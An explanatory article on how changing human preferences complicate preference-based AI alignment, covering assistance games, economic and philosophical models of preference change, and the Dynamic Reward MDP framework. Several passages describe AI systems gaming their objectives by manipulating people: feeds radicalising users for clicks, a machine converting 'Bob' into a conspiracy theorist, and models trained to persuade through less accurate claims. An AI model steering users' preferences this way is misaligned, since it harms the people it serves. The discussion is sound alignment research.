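# Preference change as a problem for AI alignment based on human preferences

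## Why changing preferences trouble AI built to serve them

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. Much of this work equates what people want with what they prefer. Designers either give a system a description of people's preferences or have it infer one, then build it to satisfy those preferences as well as it can. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticizes this approach, describes it as dominant in both theory and practice, sometimes adopted explicitly and sometimes assumed implicitly through terms like "reward" and "utility".

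An instruction to satisfy people's preferences does not settle what a machine should do when those preferences change. A student who wanted to be a surgeon may come to want something else. A person who spends an hour a day with a recommendation feed or a chatbot may end up liking different things because of it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a leading advocate of the preference-based approach, counts preference change among its unsolved problems. Kanwal and Tran (2026) find in *Constructive Alignment* that most approaches still treat preferences as fixed targets.

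### Preferences, reward functions and evidence

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome over another, and preference change is a change in that ranking. Someone who picks up an umbrella after hearing a forecast of rain has changed a belief and therefore a choice, but not their preference for staying dry.

Russell uses the word "preference" very broadly. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) describes preferences among "lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The test in Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is to imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead. You could say which life you prefer, or that you don't mind. Russell avoids the word "values" because it suggests a moral code. In a passage from the book reprinted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell asks only that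 machines learn to predict, for each person separately, which life that person would prefer.

Engineers turn preferences into numbers so that they can compute with them. A reward function does this by giving higher scores to the outcomes or actions a person ranks higher. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justifies this step. The theorem is that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as preferring A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they choose as if they were maximising the expected value of a numerical function.

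Economists infer people's preferences from their choices. In Russell's example, from an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), a diner who chooses a ham and cheese pizza over a bubblegum and pineapple one presumably prefers it. But choices can mislead, because people make mistakes. Lee Sedol played losing moves against the Go program AlphaGo, and an observer who assumed he was perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. Statements and requests are also evidence, but *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) points to a long literature on the gap between what people say they prefer and what they do.

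Ratings are the third source, and the usual one for training AI models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, describes an early version that works as a loop. The system acts, and people compare pairs of short clips of its behaviour and mark the one they prefer. An algorithm adjusts a reward function until it fits their choices, and the system then trains on that function. With language models, the raters compare written answers. Li notes that some developers use another model's judgements in place of human ones, and that some skip the separate reward function and train directly on the comparisons. In all these versions, a rating records what one rater preferred at the time.

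### The assistance game

Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) summarises his argument that nobody can list and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, so a capable machine will pursue the wrong thing with great efficiency. Russell instead proposes three principles for designers. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

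The mathematical form of this idea is the assistance game, which a human and a robot play. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it under the name in the paper's title.

1. Chance draws a starting state of the world and a parameter θ (theta), which fixes the human's reward function. Both players know the odds of each draw.
2. The human sees θ. The robot does not.
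3. At each step both players observe the state of the world and act.
4. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.
5. The world moves to a new state, the robot revises its estimate of θ in the light of what the human did, and the next step begins.

The players try to maximise the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀; θ) + γR(s₁, a₁; θ) + γ²R(s₂, a₂; θ) + …

where s is the state, a the pair of actions, and γ a discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards.

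Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A human makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. If the robot has no information about where θ lies between 0 and 1, its best guess is one half, and it makes 50 of each. Suppose the human's θ is 0.52. Left to herself, she would make two paperclips, since she likes them slightly better. But a robot that sees two paperclips will infer a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8 to her, whereas 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each, which shows the robot that she is nearly indifferent. This teaching emerges from the game without anyone programming it in.

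Russell reports that in this game, a robot uncertain about human preferences never has a reason to resist being switched off, and may have a reason to allow it, because a human reaching for the switch is evidence that something is going wrong. But the game assumes that these preferences never change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call θ a "static" parameter. It is drawn at random once, and the same θ appears in every term of the sum.

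### When the reward function moves

Suppose we extend the published example so that the human gets two turns before the robot acts. On Monday her θ is 0.9 and she makes two paperclips. By Friday it has fallen to 0.2 and she makes two staples. A robot that assumes θ is fixed and that she always chooses what she likes best can reconcile these choices only if θ is exactly 0.5, the value at which she would not care which she made. So it makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her on either day. She would have valued 90 paperclips at 81 on Monday, and she values 90 staples at 72 on Friday. The robot has treated evidence about two different sets of preferences as evidence about one, and has acted as if she were indifferent when she was not indifferent on either day.

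The robot could solve part of this problem with ordinary statistics, by giving recent behaviour more weight and estimating the current value of θ. Defining the objective is harder. If θ changes from step to step, someone must decide which value to use when scoring paperclips that the human made on Monday and still owns on Friday, and no amount of data about her behaviour can settle that choice.

When engineers score a future by adding up rewards over time, they usually rely on an assumption that Russell calls stationarity. This means that if two futures begin with the same event and you prefer one of them, you will still prefer it after the event has happened. Suppose someone is choosing between a year abroad followed by a return home and a year abroad followed by staying on. Before leaving, she prefers to return, but a year later she prefers to stay, even though both futures began with the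 same year. Russell notes that stationarity rules out such cases, that experience suggests they happen, and that rational agents need not satisfy the assumption.

Some apparent changes in preference are consistent with a fixed function. A person can prefer coffee in the morning and not at night without any change in how she ranks whole days. Discovering a preference is also consistent with a fixed function. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell says he does not know whether he would love or loathe durian, since he has never tried it. The first bite might reveal a preference he already had, and researchers have extended assistance games to people who do not know their own preferences. But the model fails when eating durian for a year turns someone who disliked it into someone who likes it.

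### Plasticity

Russell uses the word "plasticity" to mean that experience changes human preferences. *Human Compatible* discusses such human complications in chapter 9, "Complications: Us", and Russell describes plasticity briefly in the 2022 essay.

Russell begins with a puzzle about choosing to change one's own preferences. Suppose a scientist who ranks research above money is considering a job that she foresees will reverse that ranking. If she takes it, her later self will make decisions by the new ranking and steer towards futures that she now thinks are worse. Russell therefore finds it hard to explain how anyone could rationally make such a change.

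The argument is sound, but it shows only that changing one's preferences has a drawback. The scientist may think the salary worth it, because it will pay for her children's education. A smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes would gain, by his present preferences, from losing the craving. And many changes happen gradually, without people choosing them. The puzzle is pressing for AI because a machine that judged everything by the scientist's present ranking would have some reason to talk her out of the job, or out of any experience likely to change her mind.

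Protecting existing preferences from change cannot be the general rule, because if applied early enough it would prevent people from developing adult preferences. A newborn has nothing like an adult's preferences about careers, music or justice, and has to acquire them. Russell thinks children probably do this partly through a process resembling inverse reinforcement learning, the technique by which a machine works out a reward function from observed behaviour. On this account, children absorb whatever preferences would explain what the people around them do. He adds that this would give cultures some independence from the brain's dopamine-based reward system, which is much the same everywhere. Russell's account is a conjecture, but the point about newborns does not depend on it.

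Russell asks whether the machine should serve a person as of 2022, the same person as of 2035, or some average over time. An average may be a poor compromise. In the office-supplies game, the average of 0.9 and 0.2 is 0.55, and a robot using that figure makes 50 of each, the same output as the robot that wrongly believed θ was fixed. Russell refers the question of whom to serve to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2020). *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) has since formalized it with a model in which the machine's own actions can alter the reward function.

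### Serving a changing person, and changing the person served

In another essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell separates two problems that changeable preferences raise. The philosophical problem is how to decide on behalf of a person whose preferences change over time. The practical problem is how to make sure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

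Designers have to decide which of a person's changing preferences a machine should serve, and they also have to keep the machine from steering those preferences. Solving one problem would not solve the other. People's preferences would shift with age, parenthood and illness even if machines had no influence on them, so a machine making a thirty-year plan for someone would still have to choose between that person's earlier and later preferences. If designers settled that a machine should always serve whatever the person prefers at the time, a machine with influence could still score well by making the person's preferences easier to satisfy.

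In the office-supplies game, for example, a human with θ = 0.5 can get at most 50 from the robot, because every item is worth only 0.5 to her. A human with θ = 1, who cares only for paperclips, gets 90. If the robot could nudge θ before production began, and the designers scored the result by the human's final preferences, its best plan would be to make a human who values both items equally care only for paperclips. She would then be well satisfied by her new preferences. The original game prevents this only because its rules keep θ fixed. Which nudges would be acceptable is a separate question, and *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls for a new discipline to study it.

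Russell's best-known illustration is the software that selects content on social media. Companies typically design it to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. Russell argues in the book's opening chapter that such an algorithm gets more clicks by changing users than by learning what they like and showing them that. Predictable users are easier to supply with items they will click on, and people with extreme political views, he says, tend to be more predictable.

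Suppose a moderate user clicks on one in ten ordinary items and one in twenty partisan items. After seeing twenty partisan items, he becomes a partisan and clicks on three in ten of them. Over a hundred items, ordinary content earns ten clicks. Partisan content earns twenty-five, with one from the first twenty items and twenty-four from the remaining eighty. An algorithm that maximises total clicks would therefore show him partisan items, while one that considers only the next click would never start, because a moderate user is more likely to click on an ordinary item.

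The incentive exists if the objective counts future clicks, if what people see changes what they prefer, and if the changed users click more reliably. Russell supports the last condition with little more than the remark that it is hard to imagine articles that only die-hard centrists would click on. Whether exposure changes people in this way is a question for experiments. Russell nevertheless goes much further in the book, listing the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism in many countries. The argument about incentives would give designers a reason to worry about click-through as an objective even if no feed had yet radicalised anyone.

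## Whether preferences really change, and what changes them

Russell's argument about social media assumes that showing someone partisan articles can change what that person prefers. An economist might say instead that what the user ultimately wants from reading hasn't changed. He has now read enough partisan articles to know the characters and follow the quarrels, so he gets more out of each one and clicks more often. If every apparent change of preference could be explained this way, designers could give a machine a fixed reward function and concentrate on learning about people's skills, knowledge and circumstances.

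### The case for stable tastes

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker made the strongest case for this view in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). The title is an old maxim, "there is no disputing about tastes", which they reinterpret. They write that people do not argue about tastes for the same reason they do not argue about the Rocky Mountains: both will still be there next year, and both are the same for everyone.

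They offer this as a rule for research and concede that nobody can prove it directly. In their view, an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste has stopped explaining it. Assuming that tastes are constant forces the economist to keep looking for a change in incomes or prices, including non-monetary costs.

Stigler and Becker's main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that the listener wants "music appreciation", which he produces from time and skill. His utility function is U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else he enjoys. This function never changes, but listening builds skill, so each later hour of listening produces more music appreciation.

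Suppose an hour of a listener's time is worth $30. As a novice she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour, so a unit costs her $30. After years of practice she gets three units from an hour, and a unit costs her $10. She consumes more of it for the same reason that she would buy more apples if the price fell by two thirds. Stigler and Becker's formula for this hidden price is

price of appreciation = w/MP − A

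where w is the hourly wage, MP is the extra appreciation that another hour produces, and A is the value of the listening time that today's practice will save in later years. A shrinks towards zero as the listener nears the end of her life, so a young person has an additional reason to listen.

The theory also predicts when practice will lead someone to spend more time on music, which a vague appeal to a growing love of music does not. A practised listener can get three times as much appreciation in the same time. She will spend more time only if getting appreciation more quickly makes her want more than three times as much of it.

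Stigler and Becker argue that each dose of heroin reduces the user's capacity for euphoria later, which makes euphoria more expensive to produce. A user whose demand for euphoria hardly responds to its price will then take more heroin while getting less euphoria. They treat advertising as information, true or false, about what a product will do for the buyer, and reject John Kenneth Galbraith's view that its purpose is to create new wants.

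According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, economists largely abandoned the subject of preference change after Stigler and Becker's paper, believing that explanations based on constant tastes could cover every case. Philosophers have been less convinced. In *Preference Change*, a 2023 introduction to the subject, Strohmaier and Messerli point out that a model with constant tastes can fit someone's behaviour without being true. If preferences are mental states that the brain realises, it would be surprising if heroin, which disrupts the brain, left all of them unchanged. They expect growing up and pregnancy to affect preferences through similar mechanisms. The theory of constant tastes is also not always simpler, since Stigler and Becker need a hidden good called euphoria and a special assumption about the demand for it.

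The music example is persuasive because listeners plainly do acquire skill, but other cases involve no obvious skill. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses interest in parties after receiving a letter saying that someone they loved has died. The letter contains information, but it gives no reason to think that parties have become worse at providing what the person used to want from them. Economists could always posit another hidden good whose price has gone up, but the more freely they do this, the less their hypothesis rules out.

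Even if Stigler and Becker were right that people's underlying preferences are fixed, this would help a machine less than it seems. Those preferences would be over appreciation, euphoria and social distinction, none of which the machine can observe. It can observe people choosing between an evening at the opera and an evening at home, but those choices would still change.

### Preferences shaped by work and markets

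In *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Samuel Bowles (1998) argues that markets, firms and other institutions help to produce people's preferences, which makes those preferences endogenous. Most economists have instead taken preferences as given. In this they follow Thomas Hobbes, whom Bowles quotes as suggesting that we consider men as if they had sprung up from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to one another. An economist who ignores how institutions shape preferences will mispredict what a new policy does, and will also have trouble evaluating it, because the policy may change the preferences by which people judge it.

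Bowles uses "preferences" broadly, to include rankings and any other attribute of a person, apart from beliefs and abilities, that accounts for what the person does, such as values, habits, addictions and ways of construing a situation. To test whether an institution has changed people's preferences, he proposes checking whether they also behave differently where its rewards no longer apply. Different behavior under the institution's own rules is not enough evidence, because people may simply be responding to what those rules reward.

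The sociologist Melvin Kohn and his collaborators spent three decades on research that comes close to this test. They surveyed male employees in the United States, Japan and Poland, and found that men who directed their own work also valued self-direction more in their leisure and in raising their children. Independent-minded men may look for independent jobs, so Kohn's group followed some workers over time and estimated the influence in each direction. They found influence in both directions, and the job still affected the person after they accounted for the reverse. Robert Karasek used Swedish data from 1968 to 1974, when employers were redesigning many jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, and the pattern was significant in eight of the nine groups he examined.

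Bowles also describes a laboratory experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer. Groups of five played a game in which everyone does best if all contribute to a common fund, but each player does better by keeping their own money. Other groplayed a version with payoffs assigned by lot, which made contributing in each player's own interest too. After eight rounds, everyone played the ordinary game for seven more. Among groups allowed to talk, players who had started with the modified version now contributed less than those who had played the ordinary game throughout, and their questionnaire answers showed less concern with fairness. Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded that people who had never needed to think about fairness had not learned to do so.

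This evidence makes it hard to believe that institutions affect only prices and incomes, but it does not separate changes in preferences from changes in beliefs. A father who takes orders all day may teach his children obedience because he has concluded that obedient people keep their jobs. The players in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment stayed in the same groups throughout, so they may have formed different expectations of one another. Bowles himself says that few of the effects he lists have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic.

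### One refusal, two explanations

A small calculation shows why the sceptic is hard to convince. Suppose someone is choosing between a safe job, worth 6 to her, and a risky new job, worth 10 if it goes well and 0 if it does not. She thinks the new job has a 0.8 chance of going well, so its expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and she would take it.

A month later she turns the job down. She may have heard bad news about the company and lowered her estimate of its chance of success to 0.4, which makes the job worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. Or she may think its prospects are as good as ever but care less about that kind of success, so that success is worth only 5 to her and the job is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4. Either way she prefers the safe job, and an observer who sees only her choice cannot tell whether she has changed her mind about the company or about what she wants.

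Strohmaier and Messerli call her preference for one job over the other "derived" because it depends on a belief and a more basic preference. They reserve "fundamental preference change" for a change in the most basic preferences, such as how much she values success. Both kinds of change alter a ranking, but only a fundamental change alters the reward function that a machine in an assistance game is designed to learn.

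Observing more of her choices would help if the observer could control what she believes. Someone could offer her the new job with a guarantee that it will go well. She will accept if success is still worth 10 to her, and keep the safe job if it is worth 5. But the test works only if she trusts the guarantee, and the observer cannot tell whether she does from her choices alone. A machine would do better to ask her, though people cannot always say why they changed their minds. How the machine can help depends on whether her beliefs or her preferences changed. It can correct her if she has heard a false rumour about the company, but not if she has stopped caring about that sort of success, because that is not a mistake.

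### Models of a changing mind

In *Preference Change*, a collection of essays with the same title as Strohmaier and Messerli's book, Grüne-Yanoff and Hansson (2009) described preference change in the social sciences as "often invoked but rarely properly accounted for". They judged that researchers understood it little better than they had in the mid-twentieth century. They proposed starting with simple formal models of single mechanisms and leaving the large theories for later.

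One family of models, developed by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, treats preference change as a problem of restoring consistency. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2011) gives the example of a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After sampling some menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. If she changes nothing else, her preferences are circular, so she must give up at least one of the original two.

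She can make her ranking consistent again in three ways. She can move Afghan to the bottom, giving Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan, or move Chinese to the top, giving Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi. Either move reverses two of her three original comparisons. She can also reverse the whole list, which changes all three. Hansson's rule is to accept the new preference, restore consistency and otherwise change as little as possible, so it excludes the full reversal. It leaves the other two tied unless she adds that some preferences matter more and should change last.

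Grüne-Yanoff gives several reasons for this conservatism. Revising preferences takes effort. Old preferences may preserve the results of reasoning that a person has since forgotten. And a person who changed preferences needlessly would find it hard to carry out long-term plans.

The philosopher Richard Bradley contributed a different model, "Preference Kinematics", to Grüne-Yanoff and Hansson's collection. It is Bayesian, meaning that it represents beliefs as probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability. It also gives every prospect a number for its desirability. When desirabilities change and beliefs do not, the new desirability of a prospect X is

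v*(X) = v(X) + Σ [v*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p(Aᵢ | X)

Here v is desirability before the change and v* is desirability after it. The Aᵢ are the outcomes that the person has revalued, and p(Aᵢ | X) is the probability of each outcome given X. In the job example, success falls in value from 10 to 5 and has a probability of 0.8 if she takes the job, so the job's new desirability is 8 + (5 − 10) × 0.8 = 4. A fuller version of the formula allows the probabilities to change too. Bradley's model can therefore represent both explanations of her refusal, but someone has to specify which one occurred before doing the calculation.

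Grüne-Yanoff objects that people often begin with a single reversed comparison, whereas Bradley's model begins with new desirabilities for a complete set of alternatives. He imagines a customer who notices that he has changed his mind about two of the 23 dishes on a lunch menu. The customer wants to know what should happen to the rest of his ranking, but Bradley's model requires him to have settled that already. In the restaurant case, the formula allows all three new rankings and gives no reason to choose among them.

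Grüne-Yanoff tries to repair the model by adding measures of how far a new set of desirabilities is from the old one. Adding up the changes in desirability makes all three orders equally close to the original, even though one of them is a complete reversal. Counting the restaurants whose desirability has changed gives the right answer with three restaurants but the wrong one with four, because moving the favourite to last place then counts as one small change although it reverses three comparisons. He also objects that the model cannot use certain gaps in a person's preferences. Someone who has never compared Afghan with Chinese food has no preference between them to give up, and that should affect which revision is smallest.

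These criticisms are fair for the cases he chose, in which beliefs stay fixed and one comparison flips. He acknowledges that this restriction largely disadvantages Bradley's model, which can handle beliefs and preferences together. Hansson's model also has a gap. If the diner's Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants serve similar food, a new liking for Chinese food may be a good reason to rank it above both, but a rule that counts reversals cannot easily include that reason.

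Neither model solves Russell's puzzle about how anyone could rationally choose to change their own preferences. Each starts from some change and works out what else must follow. The scientist who now ranks money above research could use Hansson's rule to rearrange her other rankings, and Bradley's formula to work out how much she now values each job. But she wanted to know beforehand whether to accept the job that would change her. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating*, a later paper, examines how a person's beliefs should respond once their preferences have changed, so it doesn't address Russell's puzzle either.

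### Changed answers about kidneys

Outside the models, researchers first have to distinguish a change in someone's preferences from careless answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studied this by showing participants pairs of imaginary patients and asking which should get the only available kidney, a question on which people might be expected to have firm views. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add.

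Each session contained 60 pairs, and there were up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the position of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats. Of the 1,410 people who took part, Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient, and less consistent when the facts conflicted. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and found that models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less.

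These changes made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained neural networks on individual participants' answers and tested them on answers left out of training. The error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. Among the least stable participants, one individual model's predictions also got worse as more questions passed since its training, and the decline was significant in three of the four sessions tested.

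The researchers argue that the instability was more than random noise, because it was linked to how hard people found a choice and how many facts they took into account. But noise would also produce more changes on hard questions, since a person who is almost indifferent between two patients needs only a small lapse of attention to switch. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or become tired, and Keswani and colleagues accept that it is impossible to tell which from the choices. A developer should follow the new answers in the first case and perhaps keep the old ones in the second. The study also lasted only days and asked laypeople to make imaginary decisions, so it provides little evidence about how moral preferences develop over years.

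### Conversations and feeds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which language models tried to change people's political attitudes, whereas nobody was trying to influence the people who answered the kidney questions. The experiments involved almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers measured attitudes by asking people how far they agreed with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. The conversations moved people towards the position the model argued for. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

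Training a model specifically for persuasion increased its effect by as much as 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by as much as 27 per cent. The most successful methods worked by getting models to make more factual claims, but tended to make those claims less accurate. This suggests that much of the change was in people's beliefs. Someone who hears that a policy will reduce crime may support it more strongly while caring about crime as much as before, like the woman who turned down the job because of bad news. A lasting change in attitude is therefore not enough to show that someone's fundamental preferences have changed.

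The closest test of Russell's worry for feeds is an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to a chronological feed or one ranked by the company's algorithm for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more engaged, and some of their political views became more conservative. Users who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Some of the views measured, such as those on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, involve beliefs about what he did. Views on which policy issues deserve priority come closer to preferences, since they involve putting some concerns above others.

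The experiment does not show how long these opinions would have lasted after the seven weeks. But the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after it was switched off, which helps explain why switching it off did not undo its effects. Stigler and Becker could describe the accounts as a stock that users had built up, which kept affecting what they saw whether or not their tastes had changed.

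Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on which party people identified with or on hostility between supporters of different parties. So the experiment supports Russell's assumption that a feed can change people's political views, but not his stronger claim that it drives them to extremes. It also doesn't show whether the users whose views changed had become easier to please. They were more engaged, but they would also have been more engaged if the algorithm had only got better at finding posts they already liked.

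## Which self a machine should serve: earlier, present or later

Philosophers were arguing over which of a person's changing preferences should guide a decision long before anyone needed a rule for a machine.

### Desires a person has lost

The philosopher Derek Parfit writes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that from the age of 7 to 24 he most wanted to be a poet. Some desires apply only if they last. For example, someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if he still feels like it then. But Parfit wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. He did stop, without ever deciding that poetry mattered less. If all of a person's desires count equally, whenever he has them, Parfit has a strong reason to write poems that he has no wish to write. He thinks most people would find this hard to believe.

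Parfit argues that if past desires do not count because a person no longer has them, it is hard to explain why future desires should count, since he does not have those now either. Parfit was criticizing the theory that a rational person does whatever is best for his own life as a whole, but the argument applies equally to a machine making a thirty-year plan. If the machine weighs every year's preferences equally, it may steer an adult back to the poetry he cared about when he was young. If its designers tell it to disregard desires the person has lost, they need some other reason for counting desires he has yet to acquire.

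Parfit treats changes of ideals separately. He uses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity and risk but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that the young man cannot rationally give ideals he now thinks worthless the same weight as his present ones. If he expected to grow wiser and knew what he would then believe, he would in effect have changed his mind already.

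This gives priority to present ideals, but only for the person who holds them. Parfit says that when we judge what would be best for somebody else, we should give equal weight to all parts of their life. It may still be wrong to override what they want now, because that infringes their autonomy. Both considerations apply to a machine acting for someone, and they can conflict.

### A weighted average of selves

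Richard Pettigrew spent over a decade unsure whether to adopt a child, partly because he thought parenthood might change what he valued. Pettigrew, in the 2018 draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that a person should decide as if on behalf of a group, whose members are their past, present and future selves. The present self supplies the probabilities, and all the selves contribute to the values. The best option is the one with the highest

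V = Σₛ p(s) Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ Uₛ,ᵢ

where p(s) is the probability of outcome s if the person takes the option, Uₛ,ᵢ is the value that the self at time i places on that outcome, and αₛ,ᵢ is the weight given to that self. The weights within each outcome add up to 1.

Pettigrew's character Aneri is choosing between a job in the police and one in conservation. Police work would frustrate her now, but it would probably lead her to value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her today. Suppose she rates conservation at 6 and police work at 3, but would rate police work at 7 once she had adapted. If her present self has weight w and her later self has weight 1 − w, police work scores 3w + 7(1 − w). Conservation would not change her values, so it scores 6 whatever w is. Police work therefore scores higher only when w is below a quarter.

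The answer depends entirely on w, so Pettigrew needs to justify the weights, and doing that looks much like the original problem. He concedes much of this. He examines a series of proposed rational constraints on the weights, rejects nearly all of them, and describes the few he accepts as closer to moral requirements. Instead, he offers considerations for people to reflect on. He suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one, through shared memories and beliefs, shared values, or sacrifices that one self made and another benefits from.

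Blandine, another character, wanted for years to be a musician and has recently lost all interest in it. Her earlier selves gave up time with friends to practise and study, and her studying has earned her a place to read physics. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give their wishes some weight, much as a student might honour a dead grandmother who made sacrifices for her education.

The reply works better for Blandine than for a machine, because she can decide what she owes to her past and live with the decision. A machine would have to learn from its designers or its user how much weight to give each self, and the user's opinion about that may change too.

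### When the machine can change the judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues, including Russell, sets out the problem for a machine whose own actions can alter the person. An ordinary Markov decision process describes step-by-step choices using a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for what follows each action, and one reward function. A Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩ with these parts:

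- S is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in. Each one, θ, includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs and emotions, so it covers more than preferences.
- A is the set of actions open to the machine.
- T gives the probability of each next state and next θ, given the current state, the current θ and the action.
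- R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best by a particular θ if it has the highest expected total score when every step is scored with that θ. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call a DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is best by every θ the person could reach.

In their main example, the machine can at each step show Bob conspiracy theories, which leaves him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown the theories at −100 and inaction at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores being shown them at +100 and inaction at −100.

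If each step is scored by Bob's reward function at the time, constant influence totals −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three, while doing nothing totals 10, 20 and 30. A machine planning over three or more steps therefore gets the highest total by converting him. The case is normatively ambiguous because natural Bob would score those three steps of influence at −300 and converted Bob would score them at +300.

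Pettigrew's method does not necessarily protect Bob. If his selves at the three steps have equal weight, natural Bob has a third of the total, and influencing him scores (−300 + 300 + 300)/3 = 100, more than the 30 for leaving him alone. The machine will leave him alone only if natural Bob has over 45 per cent of the weight, because its influence creates the two later selves, who favour it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues also describe a case where influence seems welcome, with exactly the same rewards and transitions as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes being nudged until it has energised her, and then she is glad of it. Many people would side with natural Bob and with energised Diana, but a rule that uses only the rewards and transitions must treat the two cases alike.

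### Eight objectives

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. They devised one of these, ParetoUD, which first keeps only the policies that score at least as well as doing nothing under every reachable reward function. It then picks a remaining policy whose score cannot be raised under one reward function without falling under another.

| Objective and whose judgement it uses | Case for it | How it fails | Best policy for Bob over three steps |
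|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time: the person as they are at each step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards turning people into ones who give higher scores | Convert him |
| Final: the person as they are at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection to being influenced | Convert him |
| Initial: the person as they are at the start | A machine that ignores later preferences should have no reason to change them | Can lock preferences in, or change them anyway | Do nothing, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist |
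| Natural-shifts: the person they would have become without the machine | Allows for ordinary growth | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still change them | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time: the person at each step, using only policies that leave their development as it would have been | Rules out influence altogether | Rules out good influence too, and may permit little beyond inaction | Do nothing |
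| Myopic: the person at each step, with no regard for later steps | A machine that ignores the future cannot plan to profit from changed preferences | Can still change people, and is less capable | Do nothing, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist |
| Privileged: one version of the person chosen as correct | If one version is right, the machine should serve it | Somebody must choose the version, and serving it can still change the person | Depends on the version chosen |
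| ParetoUD: every version the person could reach | No version loses by the machine's existence | A single objecting version can block any action | Do nothing |

Every objective that leaves Bob alone also leaves Diana on the couch. Kanwal and Tran take this as evidence that robustness alone "collapses alignment into triviality," because a machine that must satisfy every possible version of a person may be unable to do anything unless its designers add some view about which changes are good.

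Serving initial preferences can produce what Carroll, Foote and colleagues call reward lock-in, even though it may seem safe. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learns his reward function, its best policy is to keep him one. If he returned to his natural state, the machine would convert him again over his objections. Relearning his preferences periodically might not help, since the converted Bob would want to stay a conspiracy theorist.

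A machine that optimizes the initial objective can also change a person in a direction nobody wanted. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing poetry, but his assistant could motivate him to. Judged by his initial preferences, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores it at −10 at every step. The objective does not reward the machine for changing Derek's preferences, but living the life he initially wanted changes them.

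### Planning further ahead, or less far

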